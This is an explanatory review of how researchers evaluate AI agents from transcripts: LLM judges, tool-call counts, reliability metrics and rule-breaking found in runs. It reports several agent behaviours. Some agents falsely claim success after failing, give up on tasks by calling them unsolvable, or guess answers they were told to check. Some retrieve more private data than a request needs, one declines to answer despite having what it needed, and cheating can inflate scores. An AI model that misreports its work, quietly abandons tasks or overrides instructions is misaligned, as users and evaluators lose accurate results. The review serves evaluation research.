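The correction is reliable only if the error rates used in it are accurate. The specificity in the example comes from three mistakes in 77 cases, so the judge's real rate of false flags could plausibly be 1% or 8%. With a 1% rate, the corrected rate would be about 5%, but with an 8% rate it would be zero, because false flags alone would more than explain the result. For a rare behaviour, it is usually better to read all the flagged runs, plus a random sample of the others to look for cases the judge missed.

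A judge's errors also add up across a run if one flagged message is enough to flag the whole run. If the errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of messages would flag 87% of harmless 200-message runs. AISI's resignation rates don't have this problem because they are shares of messages.

AISI first tried labelling whole runs, but the labels were less reliable. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three LLM judges with the majority label from three annotators on 200 cases from coding agents. The judges agreed well with the annotators on simple checks, such as whether the agent had read a file. They did worse on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything it did across a long log.

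Refusals seem to be relatively easy to recognise. After their keyword search failed, Dubois and colleagues built a refusal judge that read whole transcripts, and it achieved an F1 of 0.998 on 400 of them. The score would probably be a little lower on new data, because the researcher who labelled the transcripts worked on the project and knew what the judge was looking for. After reviewing the results, they widened their definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a task by claiming it can't be solved. By that definition, many of the runs in which B2 and B3 gave up would count as refusals. Refusal rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies treat giving up in the same way.

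Text patterns sometimes match human labels more often than an LLM does. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked at whether agents that had failed a task admitted it or claimed success. On 200 failed runs, a set of text patterns matched the human labels 91.5% of the time, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5. However, the comparison favours the text patterns because the sample left out every run that they had classed as ambiguous.

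A judge may make more mistakes with one model's writing than with another's, which complicates comparisons between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction to all models can reverse which of two appears better. The models in AISI's study wrote very differently. For example, A1 wrote long farewells, while B5's commentary was mostly empty. An evaluator would need human labels for each model to compare their resignation rates.

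### Transect and a run of 13 million tokens

AISI has since made this kind of analysis routine. It built Inspect Scout with the company Meridian Labs. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes its ready-made checks for refusals and for calls to unavailable tools. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, to check that cheating hasn't inflated the scores.

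Some runs are now too long for anyone to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that puts a run's events on a single timeline and links each one to its place in the transcript. Some of the data, such as token use and messages from human operators, comes directly from the log, while an LLM judge labels what the agent was doing.

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate Transect on one run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine learning paper. The assignment, which came from a finished but unpublished paper by human researchers, was to develop a method of detecting when changes in the data make a model less accurate. The agent launched sub-agents 79 times, and they produced 89% of the run's almost 13 million tokens.

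The judge, also Opus 4.7, gave each of the main agent's 580 outputs one label for its principal activity. It labelled 56 as reflecting, 27 as interpreting evidence and only 2 as hypothesising. The token counts show a similar pattern. Writing and reviewing the paper took about 10.7 million tokens, while developing ideas for a solution took about 22,000. (These counts come from a breakdown that adds up to 14.5 million tokens, more than the total given for the run.)

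The missing labels may mean that the agent spent very little effort on new ideas, but an output that contains a hypothesis can get another label if it is mainly about something else. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat the missing labels as weak evidence. The token breakdown isn't independent support, because it assigns tokens to activities using the same judge's labels.

Pilditch and colleagues had the judge label every output five times, and all five labels matched for 82% of them. They point out that this measures how repeatable the labels are, not whether they are right. If Opus 4.7 misclassifies hypothesising, it may make the same mistake all five times. Using a different model as judge would help somewhat, but human labels would be a better test. A specialist could start with the 83 outputs labelled as reflecting or interpreting evidence and count how many contain a hypothesis.

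Pilditch and colleagues got one of the clearest results without an LLM judge, by looking up references in three publication databases. They couldn't confirm 18 of the 46 references in the agent's paper, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human-written paper. Some of the 18 may be real works that the databases don't list, but a reviewer can check each one.

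## Too few and too many tool calls: EmailBench and RideWay

Some agents in AISI's study stopped calling tools partway through a run, which lowered the share of their messages that contained a call. Many evaluators report a simpler measure, the average number of tool calls per run. If two agents solve equally many tasks, the one with the lower average may be more efficient, or it may just give up at once on hard tasks. Some of the other agent's extra calls may also be checks that a careful person would make.

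### Failures without a single call

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 206 tasks in a simulated office system with email, a calendar, contacts and to-do lists. Agents had 46 tools and up to 15 iterations, where an iteration is one model response and its tool calls. Eight model configurations attempted each task once. The table shows six of them, and its fourth column is calculated from the published totals.

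| Model | Tasks passed | Failures without any call | Calls per run that used tools | Calls per run, all runs | Passed runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69 | 7 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (reasoning) | 57 | 5 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53 | 13 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 71 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
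| GPT-5 | 43 | 71 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

GPT-5 made the fewest tool calls on average, but only because it called no tool at all in 71 of its failed runs. When it did use tools, it averaged 2.8 calls per run, the same as GPT-5.4.

Inaction can even improve an agent's efficiency score, which Singh and colleagues calculate by dividing the pass rate by the average time per task. GPT-5 ranks first with 1.54 percentage points per second. Sonnet scores 1.24, although it passed 26 more tasks than GPT-5. Runs without tool calls probably helped GPT-5, because they tend to be short.

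The counts don't explain why GPT-5 made no calls. It may have refused, made up an answer, or reported that it lacked the necessary tools. Such a report could be correct, since 54 of the tasks required tools that the agents didn't have or concerned a user whose mailbox wasn't in the test. But GPT-5 passed 15 of those 54, so they can account for at most 39 of its 71 failures without a call. The other 32 or more were on tasks with no such known problem. (The model names are internal deployment labels, and Singh and colleagues didn't verify which public versions they correspond to.)

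An evaluator also needs tasks that should be done without tool calls, to distinguish inaction from restraint. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) combines 750 questions that require a tool with 250 that the model should answer directly. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 76% of the questions that required one and 78% of those that didn't, so the need for a tool made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-72B had a similar rate on the questions that required a tool, at 81%, but called one on 0% of the others.

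### Why failed runs are often longer

On EmailBench, three of the models in the table made more calls in failed runs than in passed ones, two made fewer, and GPT-5.4 made about the same number. Singh and colleagues conclude that the number of calls doesn't consistently separate passed runs from failed ones. GPT-5 averaged fewer calls in failed runs mostly because some of those runs had no calls at all. Without them, its failed runs average 2.7 calls, close to the 3.0 in its passed runs.

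As with the chemistry questions, even a consistent difference wouldn't show that extra calls help or hurt, because the passed and failed runs are on different tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks that take two calls each and 100 hard ones that take eight. It passes 80 of the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones. Its passed runs average 3.2 calls and its failed runs 6.8, even though no call did any harm. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) reports that failed runs were less efficient than successful ones and infers that unnecessary tool use makes a right answer less likely, but differences in task difficulty could produce the same pattern.

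McFadyen and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing token use on tasks that every model had solved. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, compare tool calls between pairs of models in the same way, using 191 tasks involving documents, images and other files. On the 105 tasks that both models solved, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 16 calls and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 36. Task difficulty can't explain that gap, because the tasks were the same. The comparison leaves out failures, so it needs to be reported with the success rates.

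The test itself can cause extra calls. In one EmailBench run, an agent had to create three folders and sort the inbox into them. It moved some messages, listed the inbox again, created the same three folders a second time and kept searching until it ran out of iterations, after 29 calls. Poor planning could explain this, but so could the simulated mailbox. The mailbox doesn't fully update after an agent moves messages, so an agent that checks its work may find no sign that the move succeeded. Singh and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

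### Excess effort in booking a ride

A raw count also can't show whether ten calls are a lot for a particular task. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares each run with the effort people needed. The benchmark, from the ride-hailing company Didi, has 58 tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer in Chinese and arranges a ride. The researchers ran 24 models three times on each task, and a panel of three LLM judges decided which runs succeeded.

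To obtain the reference, human annotators did the same tasks with the same tools and simulated customer. The median number of tool calls is the reference for calls, and the median number of messages to the customer is the reference for turns. For a successful run,

excess tool calls = max(0, tool calls − reference calls)

excess turns = max(0, turns − reference turns)

Han and colleagues combine these into one score. A failed run gets 0. A successful run starts at 1, which is multiplied by 0.884 for each excess call and by 0.783 for each excess turn. The weights come from 320 comparisons in which people chose the more efficient of two successful runs of the same task. An extra message to the customer lowers the logarithm of the score about twice as much as an extra tool call.

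The paper gives three examples of successful runs. The scores in the last column are calculated from the formula.

| Run | Tool calls (reference) | Turns (reference) | Excess calls | Excess turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B, ride to a McDonald's | 25 (7) | 12 (12 or more) | 18 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Kimi K2.6, airport pickup | 7 (6) | 18 (11) | 1 | 7 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, errands and airport | 16 (12) | 11 (5) | 4 | 6 | 0.14 |

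Ministral's and Kimi's runs both count as perfect in the success rate. Ministral made 25 calls for a task that typically took people seven. It searched for five wrongly guessed places before using the destination it already had, and then retried bookings. The customer might have noticed a delay, but little else. Kimi made only one call too many but asked for the same address three times, although the customer had twice told it to handle the matter itself.

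Models with the same success rate can differ in efficiency. On the 14 tasks that Han and colleagues set aside for validation, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both succeeded in 88.1% of runs, but the successful runs averaged a score of 0.80 for GPT-5.5 and 0.69 for Opus. This gap is about as large as the penalty for one extra tool call, and with only 14 tasks it could be due to chance.

Han and colleagues' most prominent example of the difference between success and efficiency is less convincing. MiMo v2.5 Pro had the highest success rate on all 58 tasks (87.4%) but ranked tenth on efficiency. The efficiency ranking uses only the 14 validation tasks and counts failures as zero. MiMo succeeded in 78.6% of those runs, so its score of 0.590 works out to 0.75 per successful run, better than Opus, which ranked ninth. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a better example. It succeeded in 82% of all runs, but its successful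 validation runs averaged only 0.58, mainly because of extra tool calls.

### When an extra call is worth making

The human reference is a typical number of calls, not the minimum. The annotators' counts for a task usually differed by about two calls, but on the task where they differed most, the counts were 16, 19 and 24. Measured against the median of 19, the annotator who made 24 calls made five too many and would score at most 0.54. An agent that needs fewer calls than the reference gets no credit for it.

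Han and colleagues tested the references by shifting them all by up to two calls and turns. The score still agreed with people's choices 79% to 81% of the time. This only weakly supports the references, because people chose between two runs of the same task, and a shift affects both runs almost equally. The references matter more for averages across tasks, which this test didn't examine.

The score predicted the human choice 91% of the time when two runs differed in turns, but did no better than chance when they differed only in tool calls. People preferred the run with fewer calls in 11 of those 22 pairs and the run with more calls in the other 11.

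Han and colleagues found that in all 11 cases where people preferred more calls, the extra calls were mainly useful checks. For example, one agent planned a sightseeing trip with 20 calls, while another made 28 and used 18 of them to check travel times between stops before choosing a route. In another case, the customer asked for a male, non-smoking driver and then changed the time of the trip. The agent that made ten calls applied this preference to the new bookings, while the one that made five dropped it. The judges had passed both runs, so the shorter run's apparent efficiency came from a mistake that the success check missed.

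Evaluators can also judge each call by what it contributes. Liu and colleagues had people work out the facts and intermediate results that could help solve each task. A call counts as effective if it finds one of these for the first time or prepares for a call that does. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 tasks that required the agent to work out its own strategy, but Astra averaged 26 calls per run and Kimi 62. In the runs they solved, 52% of Astra's calls were effective and 34% of Kimi's. Like the call count, this measure treats a deliberate double check as waste, because finding a known fact again does not count as effective.

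Extra calls can retrieve private data needlessly as well as waste time. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that look up more private data than a request requires, such as a customer's transaction history when the customer asked only for a balance. It divides the number of tools an agent called by the smallest number that would do. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio of seven models, at 1.18, but it also left out needed tools most often. An agent that omits one needed call and makes one needless call can still have a ratio of 1, so evaluators should compare which tools the agent called as well as how many.

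### Evidence found and evidence used

On research tasks, an evaluator can check whether the calls led to the necessary evidence and whether the agent used it. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,011 multiple-choice questions whose answers are in one or two scientific papers. The agent starts from a different paper and has to find those papers, mainly by following references. It has 20 turns, 200,000 tokens and 30 points for tool calls, and it uses five points each time it reads a section.

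A run counts as having found the evidence if the agent opened at least one section of every paper that contains part of the answer. The conversion rate is the share of these runs that end with the right answer. Both figures in the table combine questions that need one paper with questions that need two.

| Model | Evidence found | Conversion rate | Calls per turn | Stopped by the token limit | Ran out of points | Accuracy |
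|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82% | 96% | 1.05 | 4.4% | 0.0% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 87% | 1.74 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | 86% | 1.25 | 6.7% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 92% | 1.32 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 63% | 1.01 | 27.7% | 0.2% | 54.7% |

Opus and Sonnet were almost equally accurate, but Opus found the evidence more often, while Sonnet more often converted the evidence it found into a correct answer. A developer would try to improve Sonnet's searching and Opus's reasoning. But each model's conversion rate covers a different set of questions, so Sonnet's higher rate may partly reflect easier questions.

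The conversion rate depends on the run limits as well as on reasoning, although Park and colleagues describe it as isolating reasoning from search. If an agent finds the evidence and then runs out of tokens, the run counts as a failed conversion. This matters most for Gemini 3 Flash, which hit one of the three limits in 30% of its runs. It was right in 78% of the runs it completed, so a developer should first find out why its runs use so many tokens.

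Agents also gave many right answers without finding all the evidence. The published rates imply that Gemini 3 Pro was right in about 57% of such runs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It may have relied on abstracts, on one of two papers, or on knowledge from training. GPT-5.3 codex answered 48.6% of the study's questions correctly without any tools.

Calls per turn show whether an agent sends several calls at once. GPT-5.4 did this most and took the fewest turns of the five models in the table. It also ran out of points most often, which Park and colleagues attribute to reading too many sections. Evaluators should count both calls and turns, because the two measures can rank agents differently. In a task from Liu and colleagues, agents audited 32 receipts. GPT-6.1 Sol combined the receipts into four sheets and used 14 calls in 12 turns. GPT-6.1 Terra read each receipt separately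 but sent many calls together, using 50 calls in 9 turns.

On AgentHop, Qwen3-32B often failed to act, as GPT-5 did on EmailBench. It used only 38,000 tokens per run and hit a limit in fewer than 1% of runs, but in 45% of runs it never opened a section of any paper. Its accuracy was 13.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Fast answers in a live service

A service with real users rarely has an answer key, so its operator must rely more on the logs. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, analysed 8,537 requests from 1,136 users of SharpInsight, a Chinese-language business-analysis agent that their team operates. In its normal mode, 38.7% of answers that arrived within five seconds failed, compared with at most 0.2% of those that took between 10 and 120 seconds. Across all modes, 3.6% of answers failed.

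"Fail" here means that the service did not deliver a proper answer, for example because the text was empty or cut off. Fixed rules detect this from the logs. They don't check whether the answer is correct, so a complete report with wrong figures counts as delivered. When an LLM read and labeled a sample of conversations, it confirmed every failure the rules had flagged, but the rules had caught only a third of the failures the LLM found. The true failure rate is therefore probably higher than 3.6%.

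The short response time is probably a symptom of the answer breaking off immediately, so making the agent wait wouldn't repair it. But the operator can use response time to detect such answers and retry them automatically, which Ren and Ahn propose but haven't yet deployed. The threshold has to differ by mode, since a normal answer typically takes 50 seconds and a deliberately short one only 8.

After a failed answer, users repeated the request in their next message in 51.5% of cases, compared with 12.6% after a successful one. They also came back within seven days more often after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%), perhaps because they still needed an answer. An operator who treated return visits as a sign of satisfaction would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

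Delivery signals reveal only some of the problems. Ren and Ahn examined 107 conversations in more detail, using LLM labels as well as rules, and flagged 55 of them. The rules for delivery and other technical faults had flagged only six. For instance, long reports often contradicted themselves, but the LLM judge detected this only when it read them in full. It found about 90% of 20 reports free of contradictions when it read shortened versions, but only one of the 20 when it read the full text.

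## Whether an agent succeeds again: Princeton's reliability study

About half of SharpInsight's users repeated their request after a failed answer. A second try is worthwhile if the agent succeeds on that request six times out of ten, but not if it always fails. The overall success rate doesn't distinguish these cases because it is an average over all runs.

### Two agents that succeed 60% of the time

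Suppose agents C and D each attempt the same 100 tasks five times. C has a 60% chance of success on every task. D always solves the same 60 tasks and never solves the other 40.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 (at least one of five runs succeeds) | 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% | 60% |
| pass^5 (all five runs succeed) | 0.6⁵ = 8% | 60% |

C is the better agent if the user has a way to check its results, such as software tests. The user can then run it five times and keep an answer that passes. Without a check, D is easier to work with, because its developer can find out which tasks it fails and give those to people.

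An evaluator has to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average them. Raising D's overall success rate to the fifth power would give a pass^5 of 8% instead of 60%. For each task, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With three successes in five runs, three of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%.

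### What the study measured

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

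According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where possible. Results still varied, partly because rounding errors and server load can change a model's output.

The study divides reliability into four dimensions, which the researchers derived from safety practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

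| Dimension | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs turn out alike? | Compare results, actions and resource use across runs |
| Robustness | Does accuracy survive small changes? | Reword the instructions, change data formats or make tools fail, then divide the new accuracy by the old (at most 1) |
| Predictability | Does the agent know when it is likely to be wrong? | Ask it after each run how confident it is, from 0 to 100, and compare this with the result |
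| Safety | Does it break rules, and how badly? | An LLM judge checks transcripts against a list of rules |

Overall reliability is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide rare but catastrophic failures. Their results also appear on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website the same group maintains. The tracker has no results yet for Claude Opus 4.8 or later models.

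### How alike repeated runs are

For outcome consistency, let p̂ₜ be the share of successful runs on task t, and T the number of tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so scores from the preprint aren't comparable with current ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology* still shows the old formula.

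Resource consistency uses the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean:

resource consistency = exp(−average CV)

If resource use typically varies by 20% of its mean, the score is 0.82. At 50% it is 0.61.

Two further scores compare the actions in pairs of runs. The score for action types uses only how often each type occurs. If P and Q are the shares of each type in the two runs and M is their average, the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

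JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The paper subtracts this from 1, while the leaderboard's methodology subtracts its square root, which penalises small differences more.

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into another. The score for action order is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose one run consists of search, search, read, calculate, and another of search, read, search, calculate. Both runs use each action the same number of times, so the score for action types is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, so the score for order is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

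### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* concludes that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. The table gives averages over the two benchmarks for six of the models.

| Model and release | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
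| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Calibration and discrimination both assess the agent's stated confidence. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in about 80% of the runs in which it is 80% confident. To score calibration, the researchers sort results into ten bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

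An agent that always reports 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, so its ratings don't help a user decide which answers to check. Google's Flash models have moved in this direction on GAIA, where calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* results for Google. On τ-bench, by contrast, discrimination rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5.

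Resource use varied widely between runs. The 15 agents' average score for consistent resource use was 0.67 on GAIA and 0.82 on τ-bench, which correspond to typical variation of about 40% and 20% of the mean. But the score combines cost, elapsed time, errors and response delays with the number of calls and actions, so a busy server can lower it even if the agent works the same way each time.

On GAIA, consistency between runs averaged 0.83 for action types and 0.67 for action order. The researchers infer that agents choose similar actions but vary when they take them. Differences in run length could also explain part of the gap. If an agent searches and then reads in one run, and does that sequence twice in another, it scores 1 for action types but 0.5 for order.

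Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats. Rewording the instructions did more damage in some cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31% of its accuracy on GAIA. Safety improved a lot on τ-bench, where the judge found at least one broken rule in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's cases and 6% of GPT-5.5's.

### How much depends on accuracy

Several of the measures depend on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe them as independent of it. If an agent's accuracy is A, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2A − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.81 at 5% or 95%.

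Outcome consistency counts repeated failure as consistent, which raises Claude 3 Haiku's score. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's GAIA results, the model has the lowest accuracy, 12.9%, and ties for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. With so few successes, its consistency couldn't have been below 0.55. The researchers observe that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Consistent failure is a simpler explanation for at least some of these scores.

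Calibration can also improve without any change in how an agent judges itself. If an agent is overconfident throughout, its calibration score is 1 minus the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found all agents severely overconfident on τ-bench, so their average confidence can be estimated from the published scores. The results for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 give:

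| Model on τ-bench | Accuracy | Calibration | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.33 | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.73 | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 90% |

The three models were about equally confident. Their calibration improved because their accuracy rose closer to their confidence. On GAIA, some of the improvement seems genuine, since by the same method Claude 3 Haiku was about 75% confident and right 13% of the time, while GPT-5.2 was at most 52% confident and right 33% of the time.

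The overall score also has this problem because of how it is weighted. Consistency, predictability and robustness each count for a third, and consistency is the average of three scores, for outcomes, actions and resources. Whether the agent gets the same result again therefore makes up only a ninth of the total.

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 have the same consistency score, 0.72, and similar robustness, at 0.92 and 0.96. Their overall reliability differs (0.69 and 0.84) almost entirely because predictability rose from 0.43 to 0.82. Predictability is based on the Brier score:

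predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that was 90% confident in every run would score 0.32 at Haiku's accuracy and 0.76 at GPT-5.5's. That rise of 0.44 is slightly larger than the actual one, so greater accuracy alone could account for it.

The overall score is therefore weak evidence for or against progress. Most of its rise could come from accuracy, and it rose slowly partly because it gives old models credit for failing consistently. Developers and buyers would do better to look at the individual measures, as Rabanser and colleagues also recommend.

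The Princeton researchers argue that high capability makes an agent automatically reliable only near 100% accuracy. Agents C and D illustrate this. Still, outcome consistency cannot fall below 0.81 at 95% accuracy, so it will become less informative as agents approach perfect scores.

### How many runs are enough

The τ-bench scores appear to come from three runs per task instead of five. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy of 20.5% equals 16 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks, three runs each), but no number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) gives 20.5%. The published outcome consistency scores also fit three runs per task. Haiku's 0.761, GPT-5.2's 0.795 and GPT-5.5's 0.829 are exactly what an agent would get with mixed results on seven, six and five tasks, so GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2 is a difference of one task.

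A small number of runs also inflates outcome consistency. An agent with a 50% chance on every task should score 0, but some tasks will come out all successes or all failures by luck. Its expected score is 1/K for K runs per task, or 0.33 with three runs, 0.20 with five and 0.05 with 20. Adding tasks makes the score less noisy but doesn't remove this bias. An evaluator can correct for it:

corrected consistency = 1 − K/(K − 1) × (1 − measured consistency)

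For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, the correction lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.74. The researchers deliberately use the uncorrected version to describe the runs they observed. This is reasonable, but it means scores based on different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

It takes many more than five runs to show that an agent is dependable on one task. An agent with a true success rate of 55% will still succeed in all five runs about one time in 20. To rule out a success rate of 90% or lower with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need 29 successes in a row.

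### Succeeding again after a success

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that newer models were more reliable on five of six benchmarks. This seems to contradict the Princeton study, but the two measure reliability differently. McFadyen and colleagues count only tasks that a model solved in at least two of its five runs, while the Princeton study's outcome consistency counts every task, and a model can score well on it by failing consistently.

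An invented example shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. An old model and a new model each attempt ten tasks five times. The old model solves two tasks in three runs out of five and never solves the other eight. The new model solves four tasks every time, solves four others in four runs out of five, and never solves the remaining two.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
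| Success rate | 12% | 72% |
| Outcome consistency (Princeton) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Reliability on tasks within reach (AI Security Institute) | 60% | 90% |

The new model is less consistent by Princeton's measure because it sometimes solves tasks that the old one always failed. A user would still prefer it because it is much more likely to repeat a success.

The Princeton data can be used to estimate how often agents repeat a success. With five runs per task, if A is an agent's accuracy and C is its outcome consistency, the chance that two different runs of a task both succeed is A − 0.3125 × (1 − C). Dividing this by A gives the chance that an agent that succeeds on one run of a task also succeeds on another.

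| Model on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance of repeating a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 94% |

If some of these scores also come from three runs, the estimates in the last column would be up to eight points lower, but the pattern would remain. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash have the same outcome consistency, but Gemini is far more likely to repeat a success. GPT-5.5 has barely higher outcome consistency than GPT-5.2, but its chance of repeating a success is about 20 points higher. By this measure, which is close to the institute's, newer models did become more reliable on GAIA.

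The two studies also gave agents different opportunities to recover from mistakes. The Princeton study limited runs to ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench. McFadyen and colleagues allowed much longer runs and gave credit for the best of many submissions, so an agent that often gets its first answer wrong could still look very reliable, even though a customer who asked it to change a flight would have to accept its first attempt.

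## Successes that broke the rules: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

An agent can book the right flight while breaking the airline's rules, and a benchmark that checks only the final booking counts that run as a success. In the Princeton-led study *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) searched agents' transcripts for behaviour that scores don't measure.

### 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks

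The study tested nine models on nine benchmarks in web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. In the conference version, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) add that they chose the benchmarks from 30 candidates.

Higher spending often yielded little gain in accuracy. On a web navigation benchmark, GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

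Kapoor and colleagues also ran some models at two levels of reasoning effort. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more effort led to equal or lower accuracy. They write in their abstract that it reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, chance would produce 21 or more declines about one time in five. Most evaluations also ran each task only once, and "high" effort for the Claude models meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens. The result shows that extra reasoning didn't reliably help, but not that it did harm.

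### What the transcripts revealed

Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, Transluce's analysis tool, with GPT-5 as the judge. Their main analysis covers 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. Agents must answer questions that require web searches in AssistantBench, reproduce published research by running its code in CORE-Bench, and program scientific algorithms in SciCode.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | AssistantBench | CORE-Bench | SciCode |
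|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an instruction, successful runs | 45% | 28% | 0% |
| Broke an instruction, failed runs | 67% | 63% | 11% |
| Misused a tool, successful runs | 25% | 84% | 100% |
| Misused a tool, failed runs | 32% | 90% | 98% |

(On SciCode, a run counts as successful here if it passed at least one subtask.)

The first label covers very different behaviour on each benchmark. On AssistantBench, it means the agent answered without looking up everything it needed. One agent found the closest bar and said it was wheelchair accessible without checking. On CORE-Bench, it means the agent formatted the results file incorrectly, with wrong field names or data types.

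AssistantBench instructs agents not to guess, but a correct guess earns the same credit as a researched answer. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes lost points by following this instruction too strictly. It declined to answer even when it had found the necessary information, because it wasn't sure it was enough.

People checked 49 of the instruction labels on AssistantBench and confirmed 87%. If the judge was equally precise on successful runs, the 45% falls to about 39%. The true share could also be higher, because people didn't check runs the judge hadn't flagged. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, largely agreed with GPT-5 on one AssistantBench label, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On CORE-Bench, people confirmed all 31 labels they checked, but these recorded whether agents had verified their results, so the 28% has not been checked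 by people.

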